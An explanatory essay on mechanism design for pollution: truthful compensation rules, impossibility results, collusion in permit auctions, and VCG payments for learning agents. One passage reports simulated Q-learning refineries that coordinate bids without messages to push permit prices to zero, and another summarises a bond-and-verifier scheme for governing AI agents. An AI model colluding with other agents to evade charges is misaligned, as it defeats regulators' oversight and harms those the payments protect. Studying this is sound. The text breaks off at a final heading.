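The obvious rule is that the farm claims an amount for its harm, and the line runs if the factory agrees to pay it. If the farm knows the line is worth 10 to the factory, it will claim just under 10. The line still runs, and the farm takes nearly all the gain. But the farm usually has to guess what the line is worth, and a claim that is too high stops a line that should have run.

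Under a VCG rule that gives the farm a right to compensation, the amount the farm receives when the line runs doesn't depend on the harm it claims. The line runs if the factory's reported benefit, here 10, exceeds the farm's claimed harm, here 6. The factory then pays the claimed harm, and the farm receives the reported benefit. Exaggerating can't raise what the farm receives, but it can stop the line, and the farm would then lose a payment of 10 for a harm of 6. However, the regulator collects 6 and pays out 10, leaving a deficit of 4, which is the whole gain from the line. The deficit equals the gain whenever a line runs, because the regulator pays out the benefit and collects only the harm.

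Clarke's version does not compensate the farm. The farm pays nothing if the line runs, and if its claim stops the line, it pays the 10 the factory loses. A false claim of 12 would save the farm 6 and cost it 10, so the farm again does best by reporting honestly. The regulator now has a surplus. But the farm still bears the harm of 6 when the line runs, so it would refuse to join if staying out kept its water clean.

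| Rule | Farm claims | Does the line run? | Factory's gain | Farm's gain | Regulator's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm receives its claim | 6 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Farm receives its claim | 9.9 | Yes | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0 |
| VCG with compensation | 6 | Yes | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| VCG with compensation | 9.9 | Yes | 0.1 | 4 | −0.1 |
| VCG with compensation | 12 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clarke, no compensation | 6 | Yes | 4 | −6 | +6 |
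| Clarke, no compensation | 12 | No | 0 | −10 | +10 |

The fourth row shows a weakness of the VCG rule. A claim of 9.9 leaves the farm exactly as well off as an honest claim but costs the factory 3.9, so a farm that resents the factory has no reason to report honestly.

Giving the factory the right to pollute doesn't remove the deficit. The farm would then have to pay the factory to stop whenever the harm exceeded the benefit. The farm would pay an amount equal to the benefit the factory gave up, the factory would receive a larger amount equal to the harm the farm avoided, and the regulator would again cover the difference.

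### Why no rule does everything

A regulator would like a rule that is efficient, truthful and balanced, and that both parties join willingly. As Dasgupta and colleagues noted, the first three already conflict if honesty has to be a dominant strategy. In the 1970s, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that efficiency and this kind of honesty leave only one family of payments, the one Groves had found. When the line runs, the factory must pay the claimed harm h plus some amount A(h) that its own report can't affect. The farm must receive the reported benefit b plus some amount F(b) that its own claim can't affect. When the line stays off, only A(h) and F(b) change hands. If the budget is to balance in every case, then

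G(b, h) = A(h) − F(b),

where G is the gain from the line, which is b − h if that is positive and zero otherwise.

The gain would thus have to be the sum of one part that depends only on the harm and another that depends only on the benefit. Benefits of 10 and 4 and harms of 6 and 2 show that it isn't. If it were, G(10, 6) + G(4, 2) would equal G(10, 2) + G(4, 6), because both would contain the same four parts. But the first is 4 + 2 = 6 and the second is 8 + 0 = 8.

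Bayes-Nash truthfulness is compatible with efficiency and a balanced budget, but the conflict returns once the parties are free to refuse. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for a buyer and a seller with one object between them. Here the object is permission to run the line, which the farm sells and the factory buys. The result needs five premises:

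1. The factory alone knows its benefit and the farm alone knows its harm, and neither number gives any clue to the other.
2. The possible benefits and harms overlap, so nobody can tell in advance whether the line is worth running. (If every benefit were above 9 and every harm below it, a fixed price of 9 would do.)
3. An extra unit of money is worth the same to a party however much it already has.
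4. No outside money comes in.
5. Each party can refuse after learning its own number, and a refusal keeps the line off.

The proof is short if benefit and harm both lie between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Under an efficient rule, the line runs whenever h is below b, so a factory with benefit b runs it with probability b. A factory with a slightly higher benefit could file the same report as the one just below it and earn its extra benefit whenever the line ran. An honest report has to leave it at least as well off. Adding up these steps from 0 to b gives the factory an average profit of at least b²/2, provided that the factory with the lowest benefit doesn't lose by joining. This lower bound averages 1/6 over all possible factories. By the same reasoning, a farm with harm h must come out ahead by at least (1 − h)²/2, which also averages 1/6.

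The two parties must therefore receive 1/3 between them, but efficient decisions produce an average gain of only 1/6. An outside subsidy would have to cover the other 1/6, so it would equal the entire gain it makes possible.

Without a subsidy, the regulator has to stop some worthwhile lines. If the line runs only when the benefit exceeds the harm by at least d, the parties have to keep (1 − d)³/3, and the lines that run yield (1 − d)²(1 + 2d)/6. The budget balances when these are equal, at d = 1/4. The line then runs in 28% of cases instead of the efficient 50%, but the rule achieves 27/32 of the possible gain, or about 84%, because the worthwhile lines it stops are those whose benefit exceeds the harm by the least. No balanced and voluntary rule does better in this case. Letting the farm name its price achieves 75%.

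A sealed-bid rule can reach the 84%. The factory writes down an offer and the farm writes down a demand. If the offer is at least as high as the demand, the line runs and the factory pays the farm the price halfway between them. In one equilibrium, the factory offers 2b/3 + 1/12 and the farm demands 2h/3 + 1/4, so the line runs only if the benefit b exceeds the harm h by at least 1/4. If the values run from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 1, this hurdle becomes 5. In the example, the factory offers 8.33 for its benefit of 10 and the farm demands 9 for its harm of 6, so the line doesn't run and they forgo a gain of 4.

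More victims make the problem worse. Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, modeled a polluter that has to settle with the people it harms, and found that private information can keep pollution below the efficient level. Suppose a plant would earn 700 and harm a thousand residents by between 0 and 1 each, for a total of 500. A single claim almost never decides whether the plant goes ahead. If higher claims brought more compensation, everyone would file them, so compensation has to be about the same for all. To win over the worst-affected residents, it must be close to 1 each, which adds up to about 1,000, more than the plant would earn. Large numbers usually help in ordinary markets because a buyer can leave an unreasonable seller for another, but the plant can't replace a resident who holds out.

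### False claims in the laboratory

If a balanced and voluntary rule can't also be truthful and efficient, it matters how much damage false claims do. *Allocation, externalities, and the fair division approach* (Weiland, 2008) tested four rules that make taking part worthwhile but don make honesty the best choice. In each of 50 rounds, 120 students in Jena bid in new groups of three for a licence to operate an industrial plant. The licence was worth between 125 and 200 to the winner, and each loser suffered damage of between 1 and 50. Both numbers were private.

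Under two of the rules, every student reported both numbers. The licence went to the student whose claimed value, minus the others' claimed damages, was highest. Under the first of these rules, the winner paid each loser the damage that loser had claimed, plus a third of the surplus implied by the claims. The second rule differed only in basing the shares on the runner-up's surplus. Under the other two rules, each student reported only the surplus they expected to create by winning. One of these rules divided the highest figure equally and the other divided the second-highest, with no separate compensation for damage.

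Under the two rules where bidders reported damages, 77.7% and 75.1% overstated them. Only about 5% of bids were exactly true. The claims correlated weakly with the real damages (0.15 and 0.12), whereas the correlations for the value of the licence were 0.46 and 0.39. Honesty also became rarer as students gained experience.

By Weiland's regression estimates, the four rules still captured roughly 90% to 95% of the possible surplus on average. The best rule required a single figure and made the winner share its own stated surplus. Weiland concludes that untruthful reporting is of secondary economic importance.

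The design of the experiment makes that conclusion hard to extend to a real polluter. Random bids alone would have captured 83.5% of the surplus. Exaggeration also largely cancels out in the choice of a winner, because each student's inflated damage claim counts against both of the others. If all three had claimed the maximum damage of 50 and stated their values honestly, the highest value would have won, and the group would have captured about 97% of the surplus without learning anything about damages. Weiland notes that without limits such as this cap, losers would have had reason to inflate their claims until winning became a loss. Every possible plant was also worth building, so the students never had to decide whether to build at all, whereas on the river false claims distort the decision whether to run the line at all.

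### Giving up one of the premises

In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, and separately Kenneth Arrow, published a rule that is efficient, balanced and Bayes-Nash truthful but not voluntary. Each party's report determines a payment equal to its average effect on the other, taken over all the numbers the other might have. A party's own claim therefore has no influence on the payment it receives, and the regulator can pass the money straight across. When values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, one version has the factory pay the farm

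1/4 + (b² − h²)/2.

On the scale from 0 to 20, if a factory has a benefit of 10 and a farm has a harm of 6, the line runs, the factory pays the farm 6.6, and both gain. But if the line is worth only 4 to the factory, it stays off and the factory still pays 4.5. A factory that knew its line was worth only 4 would stay out of the scheme. So would a farm with a harm close to 20, which would have to pay about 1.7 on average although the line would almost never run. Changing the constant of 1/4 doesn't help, because the least profitable factory joins only if the constant is at most 1/6 and the most vulnerable farm joins only if it is at least 1/3.

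However, both would sign if they had to decide before learning their own numbers, since each gains about 1.7 on average. Goldluecke and Schmitz (2018) note that a contract can reach the efficient outcome if the harmed party learns its harm only after signing. They find that this no longer holds if the contract can't require the harmed party to pay. The best available contract then allows too little pollution when the harm is slight and too much when it is severe, so total pollution can exceed the efficient level.

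The law could also change what happens when someone refuses. Suppose it lets the line run every other day unless the parties agree otherwise. A factory with little to gain would then want to sell its days, and a farm with little to lose would want to sell its own. In the example with equally likely values, the parties together now need to keep only 1/12 to be willing to join, and efficient decisions gain 1/6 over the default. The payment rule above works without the constant of 1/4, and each party expects at least to break even after learning its own number. The impossibility therefore depends partly on one side holding the whole right at the start. An equal split works here because the benefit and the harm come from the same range, and a regulator who knew less about them might choose a bad split.

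The assumption that harms are unrelated is also open to doubt, because two farms on the same river probably suffer together. Each farm's claim is then evidence about the other's harm. A regulator could use this by making each farm's payment partly a bet on its neighbour's claim, with odds that favour only a farm that reports honestly. But a farm that loses the bet has to pay. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, studies a polluting plant's neighbours, whose harms are private but related, and assumes that payments can't be negative. He finds that truthful rules then face a constraint similar to the one for unrelated harms.

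Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party however much money it has. If people want more of a good as they get richer, as they may with clean water, efficient trade is possible as long as their preferences don't depend too strongly on their private information. They also cite Preston McAfee's 1991 result that efficient trade can be possible if the expected gains are large and an uninformed third party absorbs any budget imbalance. A government could be that third party if its taxpayers accepted occasional losses.

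### Neighbours who know the harm

Hal Varian's compensation mechanism, published in 1994, achieves efficiency, a balanced budget and voluntary participation when the factory and the farm know each other's costs and only the regulator doesn't. In the river example with firm 1 as the only polluter, the firm's abatement cost is (12 − x)²/2 and the farm's damage is x²/2 when the firm emits x units, so the efficient outcome is 6 units at a price of 6.

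1. The firm and the farm each name a price per unit at the same time. The farm's number is the price the firm will pay, and the firm's number is the compensation the farm will receive.
2. The firm chooses its emissions and pays the farm's price on each unit, plus a fine that grows with the gap between the two numbers. The farm receives the firm's price on each unit.

The fine gives the firm a reason to name the price it expects the farm to name. Suppose both name 8. The firm emits 4 units, and the farm receives 8 for each. One more unit would cost the farm only about 4, so the farm wants the firm to emit more and can get it to do so by naming a lower price. If both name 6, the firm emits 6 units, the last unit costs the farm exactly what it receives for it, and neither side wants to change its price. The firm pays the farm 36 for damage of 18 and spends another 18 on abatement. Its total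 of 54 is less than the 72 it would spend if it were allowed no emissions. Both are therefore better off than with a clean river. Varian suggests adding a final stage in which either party can veto the result, to protect them from each other's mistakes.

Parties who know less might find the price by trial and error. In Varian's adjustment process, the firm repeats the farm's last price, and the farm moves its own price a little in whichever direction would have earned it more. With small steps, the price settles at 6. If the farm instead jumps to its best response to the last compensation each time, a price that starts at 8 swings between 8 and 4 forever. The process also assumes a naive farm, since one that notices the firm copying its price can hold it at 8 and earn 24 per round instead of 18.

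Varian and James Andreoni tested a simpler version in the laboratory. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma could each offer to pay the other for cooperating, and Varian reports that the players quickly reached the predicted outcome. But they could see each other's payoffs, which gave them the knowledge the mechanism requires, so the test doesn't show what happens when a firm has only a rough idea of what its discharge costs a farm.

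### Payments relative to the average

A paper on the American Economic Association's 2026 programme seems at first to avoid the conflict altogether. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose what they call Coasean transfers, after the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that polluters and victims could bargain their way to an efficient outcome. Each agent i receives

T_i = (a_i − A) × p(Ω),

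where a_i is the agent's action (for example, how much it cleans up), A is the average action of all agents, and Ω is an outcome that everyone can observe, such as the state of the river. If three firms clean up 8, 5 and 2 units and the price is 7, the first receives 21, the second nothing, and the third pays 21. The payments always add up to zero because deviations from an average do.

The regulator announces a price schedule in advance but computes the price only after seeing the outcome, Ω. The price is p(Ω) = κS′(Ω), where S′ is the social value of a slightly better outcome and κ is the amount by which a unit of average action improves it. If the river turns out dirtier than people expected, the price rises, and firms that predicted this earn more for having cleaned up. Firms therefore act on what they privately know without reporting it to anyone. Andrei and Garlappi prove that the result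 is the best any planner could achieve while the information stays dispersed. A tax fixed in advance does worse because it doesn't change with the outcome.

The proof assumes a continuum of agents, each too small to affect the average or the outcome. It also assumes that the regulator can observe every agent's action, that the outcome is verifiable, and that actions affect other people only through this outcome. Most importantly, the regulator must know S and κ. In the river example, S includes the farm's losses, so the regulator must already know the damage function that the farm's claims were supposed to supply. The scheme therefore belongs with the rules for learning about abatement and doesn't resolve the conflict over damage claims.

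Andrei and Garlappi's scheme also relies on a weaker version of voluntary participation than Myerson and Satterthwaite's result. Agents are willing to join before they receive their private information, as in d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's rule. Later, a firm may find that the price is likely to move against it and oppose the scheme. Andrei and Garlappi leave the case of finitely many agents to others. With two firms, an extra unit of cleaning by one raises the average it is compared with by half a unit, so the firm earns only half the price. Comparing each firm with the average of the others would fix this and keep the budget balanced, but a large firm could still influence the price through the outcome.

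### When the agent knows the danger best

So far, the farm has known how much harm it suffers. But the agent causing the harm often knows more, because it chose the process and has seen the safety tests. Suppose a leak from the line would cost the farm 100, and only the factory knows whether the chance of a leak is 2% or 20%. The line still earns 10. If the line is safe, the expected harm is 2 and it should run. If it is risky, the expected harm is 20 and it should not.

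A VCG payment charges the factory for the farm's expected loss, but the regulator can now learn that loss only from the factory. A factory with a risky line will report a 2% risk, pay 2 and keep 8. A VCG rule encourages honesty only when the price comes from someone else's report, and here it comes from the factory's own. The regulator could ignore the report and charge the average expected harm, which is 11 if both risks are equally likely, but that would stop the safe line as well.

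A more elaborate set of payments would not help. A factory with a safe line and one with a risky line both earn 10 and care only about their own profit, so they rank every possible offer the same way, and any terms that attract the safe factory also attract the risky one. A price can separate them only if the risky line happens to be less profitable. If it earned 6, a charge of 8 would stop it and let the safe line run. But if it earned 13 because the factory had saved on maintenance, the risky factory would accept any charge that the safe one would.

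Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu turned this into a general impossibility result in 2001. When agents' private information has several dimensions, affects other people's payoffs, and is independent across agents, no rule is both efficient and Bayes-Nash truthful, apart from exceptional cases. This impossibility is more severe than Myerson and Satterthwaite's because unlimited subsidies and compulsory participation don't remove it.

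In 2004, Claudio Mezzetti found a solution that delays payments until after the outcome. In his mechanism, the agents first report what they know, and the regulator decides. After experiencing the result, they report their actual payoffs, and only then settle the payments. In the example, the factory pays 100 if a leak occurs and nothing otherwise. It expects to pay 2 for a safe line and 20 for a risky one, so its expected payment equals the true expected harm, and the regulator never needs to know the risk. A factory with a risky line now prefers to report the risk and keep the line off.

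This works only if the harm appears before the final payment and the factory still has the money to pay for it. The farm would exaggerate its loss in its second report if its compensation rose with that report, so Mezzetti makes each agent's payment independent of its own second report. Because the farm is then paid the same whatever loss it reports, it has no incentive to tell the truth, and a farm with a grudge could claim a loss of 500 at no cost to itself.

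A natural response is to have someone else establish the loss. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose this for governing AI agents, programs that act for the company or public body that deploys them. Before each period, the people affected by such a program can pay into one fund to authorise it or another to halt it. The deployer posts a bond. If the program runs and a verifier finds that it caused harm, the deployer forfeits the bond, and the money goes to objectors whose harm the verifier has confirmed. The amount each objector receives depends on the assessed harm, not on how much or how early they paid in.

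These restrictions remove the motive to pose as a victim. Someone who expects to benefit from the program can't collect compensation by paying to halt it, because the verifier would find no harm. Chandra and colleagues prove that people who expect to lose from the program will contribute only to the halt fund. Those who expect to gain will contribute only to the authorisation fund, provided that their contribution plus the bonus they would receive if the program didn't run is no more than their benefit. Both results assume that the verifier assesses harm correctly, so the payment rule doesn't ensure honest claims by itself.

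The compensation rule pays only objectors, so a person who trusted the program and was harmed by it receives nothing. The payout always equals the bond, so a bond of 20 pays 20 whether the harm was 6 or 200. The deployer therefore faces the right price only if the bond happens to match the harm.

Chandra and colleagues divide the verifier's work in two. Hardware can attest which model ran and how much computing power it used. An audit or a court-like process, with time for challenges and appeals, decides whether the program harmed anyone. They call this second part the one that people have to trust. They consider the mechanism unsuitable where harm is diffuse, delayed or contested, which would exclude much ordinary pollution. They do not settle what to do about a program that wins over the people whose contributions decide whether it runs.

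## Collusion, merged and divided accounts, and agents that learn to bid

The regulator calculates each agent's VCG payment by removing that agent and taking the other reports as given. An agent therefore can't gain by lying alone, but two agents who coordinate their reports can each lower what the other pays.

The two firms on the river can do this in Montero's auction. If they bid separately and honestly, they pay 28.75 and 13, or 41.75 in total. Suppose they agree that firm 2 will stay away and firm 1 will bid for both, asking at each price for as many licences as the two would want together. The price is still 7 and the auction still issues seven licences. But firm 1 now looks like the only firm on the river, so it gets back half of the 49 it owes and pays 24.5. It then passes two licences to firm 2, and they share the saving of 17.25.

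Firm 2 has no reason to break the agreement by bidding secretly. The first licence it won would cost at least 7, and once firm 1 has given it two licences, a third is worth less than 7 to it. Firm 2 only has to trust firm 1 to hand over the two licences.

### Why the ring doesn't pollute more

The ring lowers the regulator's revenue, but the firms still emit 5 and 2 units, so the harm to the farm is unchanged. Montero claims that firms still bid honestly when they collude. Here that is true of the combined bid, but not of firm 2's own bid, which is zero.

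The reason lies in a lower limit on each firm's payment. Suppose firm i disappeared and the others went on emitting exactly as much as now. Their abatement costs would stay the same, and damage would fall from D(X) to D(X − x_i). If the others also adjusted their emissions, they could only gain more. Firm i's presence therefore costs everyone else at least this difference, and its payment T_i satisfies

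T_i ≥ D(X) − D(X − x_i).

The other firms' reported costs cancel out of the comparison, so no combination of lies can push a payment below this limit. The limit is 24.5 − 2 = 22.5 for firm 1 and 24.5 − 12.5 = 12 for firm 2.

Now suppose damage is convex. The formula charges every firm as if its own units came last, when they do the most harm, so the limits add up to at least the total damage, D(X). Whatever the firms agree to report, their combined abatement costs and payments can't be less than the social cost. If they bid as one firm, their joint cost equals the social cost, and they minimize it by choosing the efficient emissions. If some firms stay outside the ring, the same argument applies, except that the price schedule the outsiders' bids leave for the ring replaces marginal damage.

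The outcome depends largely on whether firm 1 can pass licences to firm 2. If it can't, the ring's cheapest plan is for firm 1 to bid honestly for itself and for firm 2 to do without licences. Firm 1 then emits 6 units and pays firm 2 to clean up all of its own emissions. The river is a little cleaner than it should be, but social cost rises to 76.5.

| Arrangement | Emissions of firms 1 and 2 | Total paid to regulator | Firms' joint cost | Social cost |
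|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montero's auction, separate honest bids | 5 and 2 | 41.75 | 90.75 | 73.5 |
| Montero's auction, one joint bid | 5 and 2 | 24.5 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| Montero's auction, ring can't transfer licences | 6 and 0 | 18 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| Auction of exactly seven permits, one joint bid | 5 and 2 | 0 | 49 | 73.5 |

The last row shows what happens if the regulator fixes the number of permits in advance and sells them at a single market-clearing price. The ring asks for seven permits at a price close to zero, nobody bids against it, and the sale raises almost nothing to compensate the farm. In Montero's auction, the regulator decides how many permits to issue after seeing the bids, so a low bid gets few. The ring's joint bid there still raises 24.5, just enough to compensate the farm.

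McAdams (2002), in *Modifying the Uniform-Price Auction to Eliminate ‘Collusive-Seeming Equilibria’*, finds a similar benefit in auctions where electricity suppliers compete to sell at one price. Bidding can settle into a pattern that looks like collusion. The auctioneer can eliminate this pattern by keeping the option to increase the quantity after receiving the bids, or by splitting a small amount of cash among bidders whose orders it can't fill completely.

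### Lies that cover for each other

When damage is not convex, a group can escape the charge entirely. Suppose the farm loses a harvest worth 40 if either firm discharges, and a second discharge does no further damage. Each firm could stop at a cost of 10, so both should stop. If both report honestly, both stop and neither owes a charge.

If both firms claim that stopping would cost them 100, the regulator lets them both discharge. It then asks what would have happened without firm 1. Firm 2 would still have discharged and the harvest would still have been lost, so firm 1 seems to make no difference and pays nothing. Firm 2 pays nothing for the same reason. The farm loses 40, and each firm saves 10. If only firm 1 had lied, it would have owed 30 instead of nothing, which is the 40 lost by the farm minus the 10 firm 2 saved by not having to stop.

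Harmed parties can do the same when the regulator relies on them to report the damage. Suppose a production line earns its factory 10 and costs two farms 2 each, and the regulator uses Clarke's version of the rule, in which a farm pays only if its own claim changes the decision. If only one farm falsely claimed 20, it would stop the line and owe 8, the net gain the others lost. But if both claim 20, neither pays, because either claim alone would have stopped the line, and the factory loses 10 to spare the farms a total of 4.

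Collusion between the factory and a farm could cost the regulator more. Under the VCG rule with compensation, if the factory reports a benefit of 1,000 and the farm claims no harm, the factory pays nothing and the regulator owes the farm 1,000. Under Clarke's rule, the two could only avoid the charge. If they shared their gains and losses, they would still run the line only when the factory's benefit exceeded the farm's harm, but they could ignore harm to anyone else downstream whom the farm's claim was supposed to cover.

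Rules that no group can exploit are hard to design. *Collusion-proof and fair auctions* shows that, in the standard auction model, a non-trivial rule can treat bidders symmetrically and leave no group anything to gain from false reports if bidders' values come from a finite set. No such rule exists if the values can fall anywhere in an interval. Abatement costs vary over an interval, although a regulator could make firms choose from a short list of figures and accept the rounding errors. The result doesn't directly cover an auction with a variable number of licences, but Montero's auction also lets a group gain from false reports, since the ring saves 17.25. Under convex damage, the ring still has no reason to increase the harm, a weaker property that probably matters more to the farm.

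### One polluter with several accounts

Firms can gain by merging bids under Montero's rule, but some charges reward splitting emissions across accounts. Suppose the regulator charges each account x²/2 for its own x units, regardless of the other accounts. A firm that emits 8 units pays 32 through one account. If it splits them equally between two accounts, it pays 8 on each, or 16 in total. With n equal accounts it pays 32/n, so the charge almost disappears if accounts are cheap to open.

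A registration fee limits this but doesn't stop it. If each account costs 2 to open, the firm does best with four accounts, paying 8 in fees and 8 in charges. That total of 16 is less than half the 34 it would pay with a single account. The fee also falls on small firms that never intended to divide their accounts.

The direct defence is to add up the emissions of all accounts under common control and charge for the total, which restores the bill of 32. To do this, the regulator has to know who controls each account. A firm can register subsidiaries or ask a supplier to hold an account for it, and the saving from dividing its emissions gives it a reason to hide the connection. A regulator that wrongly links two independent firms will charge them as if they were one.

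Even perfect ownership records would not make this charge equal the damage. Two independent firms that emit 4 units each into the same river cause damage of 32, just as one firm emitting 8 units does, but together they pay only 16 because each firm's charge ignores the other's emissions. A tax based on everyone's total emissions would count them, but *A Montero auction mechanism for regulating unobserved use of the commons* warns that such taxes are vulnerable to collusion.

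Montero's auction counts them too, and with convex damage it gives a firm no reason to divide its account. If firm 1 is alone on the river, it pays 18 for its six licences. If it poses as two bidders, each with half of its demand, each gets three licences and pays 15, for a total of 30. More generally, the lower limit on a group's payments also applies to several accounts with one owner. The protection fails in the same cases as before. In the example with two farms, a single farm registered under two names could submit both inflated claims and stop the line without paying anything.

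### VCG charges at every step

The payment rules above cover a single round. Over many rounds, a report can affect later charges as well as the current one, so an agent may gain overall from a lie that loses money at first. *The Strategic LQG System* (2018) explains that extending VCG payments directly to this setting doesn't guarantee honesty. It proposes layered payments that separate the effect of the current bid from later payoffs. With these payments, honest reporting is a dominant strategy for the systems it studies, provided that the system's parameters are known and the agents are rational.

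Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, use VCG payments to control harm among reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn from experience which actions bring them the most reward. The protocol repeats four steps:

1. Each agent submits a valuation, which gives a number for every joint action the group could take.
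2. The mechanism chooses the joint action with the highest total valuation.
3. The environment responds, and each agent receives an observation and a reward.
4. Each agent i pays a VCG charge for that step:

p_i = max_a Σ v_j(a) − Σ v_j(a*), with both sums over all agents j other than i.

Here a* is the chosen action, and the first term is the best total the others could have had if the mechanism had ignored agent i. An agent tries to maximize its rewards minus its payments over the steps it looks ahead.

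The difficult part is working out what an honest valuation should include. Ng and colleagues define it as the rewards an agent expects from an action, now and later, minus the charges it expects in later steps. One of their examples shows why the later charges matter. A factory can make one unit of a perishable product in each of two periods. Agents A, B and C value a unit at 100, 80 and 60, and C arrives only in the second period. The best plan serves A and B, in either order.

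If the agents leave future charges out of their valuations, whoever is served first pays nothing, because C hasn't arrived yet, and whoever is served second pays 60 for displacing C. B can then report a value of 81 instead of 80 for being served first, which breaks a tie in B's favor and avoids the charge of 60. If the valuations include future charges, A and B each pay 60 in either order, so B no longer gains by lying. The drawback is that the mechanism collects 120 instead of 60.

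With this definition, the protocol is Bayes-Nash truthful. The proof works backwards from the last step, where no future remains and the usual VCG argument applies. At each earlier step, the agent's expected rewards minus charges equal the group's total valuation minus a term the agent can't influence, so the agent does best when the mechanism chooses the action with the highest true total.

The proof requires every agent to know exactly how the environment will respond to every joint action, and to calculate its valuation in the prescribed way. Ng and colleagues call these assumptions extreme. To show why agents need a common method, they describe two agents at the entrance to a tunnel that only one can enter. The treasure at the end is worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second. If both report what the treasure is worth to them, the first wins and pays 90. But if the first, with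 no intent to deceive, subtracts the 90 it expects to pay and reports 10, while the second still reports 90, the second wins and pays 10, even though it values the treasure less.

Ng and colleagues also prove that agents don't lose by joining, provided that all valuations are zero or positive. A farm that can only lose from an upstream discharge doesn't meet that condition, and the protocol doesn't compensate it, because the mechanism in its standard form never pays agents. The protocol also counts payments as losses when it adds up welfare, whereas the river example treated them as transfers. It can therefore select a plan with low future charges over one that produces more.

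Charging for the whole plan at once can secure a stronger form of honesty. *Pessimism meets VCG* (2022) uses a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next. It defines an agent's price as the most that everyone else could have earned over the entire period without that agent, minus what they earn under the chosen plan. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, and no agent pays more than the reward it reported.

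### Agents that don't yet know what to report

A learning agent usually starts without the knowledge these proofs require. It has to estimate how the environment works from its own experience, and estimate its payments from other agents' past behavior. Ng and colleagues describe algorithms for both tasks. They also note that the learning has to happen while the mechanism is already choosing actions, so the mechanism must sometimes try an action that looks inferior to find out what it is worth.

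*VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (2020) studies agents that discover their values only through repeated rounds. Its algorithm ensures honesty and voluntary participation only in the long run. The paper also measures how far outcomes fall short of the VCG result for the agents, the seller and society. Over T rounds, the total shortfall must grow at least in proportion to T^(2/3), even if every agent reports honestly. The average shortfall per round can therefore shrink no faster than T^(−1/3), so reducing it to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many rounds. Ng and colleagues conclude from this work that truthfulness is harder to achieve when agents must learn their own valuations, and say that their protocol may have the same problem.

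The regulator could do the learning instead. To calculate a VCG charge, it has to estimate how the others would have fared without each agent, a situation it may never have seen. Ng and colleagues describe a method that starts with a period of pure exploration to collect the data for this. This regulator can use every agent's reported rewards, but the method seems to require that all agents plan equally far ahead. Agents that learn separately can plan different distances ahead, but each usually sees only part of the data.

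### Two refineries and 15,000 permits

Ng and colleagues test learned bidding in a simulated market with two oil refineries. Each earns 20 cents per litre of fuel before paying for permits and can produce up to 100 million litres a day. Refinery 2 emits twice as much greenhouse gas as refinery 1 for the same output. With no price on emissions, both produce at full capacity and together emit 302,664 tons a day. A fixed charge of $190 per ton would reduce this to about 28,000 tons.

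The regulator instead sells 15,000 permits a day, in five successive blocks of 3,000. The higher bidder wins each block and pays the other's bid. Under the simple strategy, a refinery bids the full profit it could make from the extra fuel each block lets it produce. Refinery 1 bids $8.4m for the first block, wins, and pays refinery 2's bid of $6.1m. A second block would add much less to refinery 1's output, so it bids only $1.6m, and refinery 2 wins that block for $1.6m. By the end of the day, refinery 1 has made $3.1m and refinery 2 has made $5.3m, although refinery 1 is cleaner.

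In the other simulations the refineries use Q-learning, a method that estimates what each possible bid will eventually earn in each situation and updates the estimate after every result. Each refinery sees how many permits both hold and can bid anything from zero to $8.4m, in steps of $50,000. If each learns to maximize its own profit, each ends up with about $9m, and the average permit price settles at $100. If both learn to maximize their joint profit, they make $19.49m together and the price falls to zero.

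| Bidding | Refinery 1's profit | Refinery 2's profit | Average permit price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple bids, block by block | $3.1m | $5.3m | about $750 |
| One sale of all permits, VCG payments (calculated) | about $8.9m | about $7.1m | about $235 |
| Learned bids, own profit | about $9m | about $9m | $100 |
| Learned bids, joint profit | $19.49m together | | $0 |

The VCG row comes from the refineries' emission curves, not from the simulations. The simple bids ignore the blocks still to come, so they aren't honest in the protocol's sense. Refinery 1 pays $6.1m for the first block even though refinery 2 could buy a later one instead. Much of the learners' improvement, from $3.1m and $5.3m to about $9m each, therefore comes from not overpaying. But the learners pay only about $1.5m for all the permits, less than half of the $3.5m that VCG payments would bring in, so they also pay less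 than the harm they impose on each other.

In the joint-profit result, two programs coordinate without exchanging messages, and each sees only the permit holdings. Both bid zero for the first block, and a random tie-break decides who gets it. The winner lets the other have the second block, and they then follow a fixed order that gives refinery 1 nine thousand permits in total and refinery 2 six thousand. However, the experimenters had rewarded each refinery for their joint profit, as if one company owned both. The simulation therefore shows that agents with a common interest can find a collusive plan by themselves, but it does not show that competitors would do the same. The self-interested learners did not drive the price to zero.

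Rivalry can cause losses too. In another simulation, each refinery also lost reward whenever the other made a profit. The average price rose to around $550, and the refineries sometimes paid more for permits than they would earn from the fuel. In one sample run, refinery 1 won every block and produced 62.2 million litres, while the colluding refineries had produced 97.4 million with the same number of permits.

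Collusion moved money from the regulator to the refineries but did not increase emissions, because the cap stayed at 15,000 permits whatever the refineries bid. The simulation assumes that the refineries never emit more than their permits allow. In Montero's auction with damage of $190 per ton, refineries maximizing their joint profit would still have had to pay $190 for every permit.

### A guarantee against groups

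Ng and colleagues also adapt a rule that does resist collusion, the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism. Whenever one agent's report changes what the regulator expects another to earn, the two settle the difference with a payment. These payments always add up to zero. An honest agent is then guaranteed a certain expected total, whatever the others report, and the guaranteed amounts add up to the best total the whole group could achieve.

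This means agents gain nothing by colluding. Suppose three agents have guarantees of 10, 20 and 30, so the best possible total is 60. If the first two collude, the third still gets at least 30 by being honest. That leaves at most 30 for the first two, which is what they were already guaranteed together.

The regulator has to know more in return, because it must be able to estimate every agent's valuation itself to tell how much difference each report makes. For the river, it needs a good model of both firms' costs before either reports. In the ordinary VCG protocol, only the agents need to make such estimates.

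### One agent that outweighs the rest

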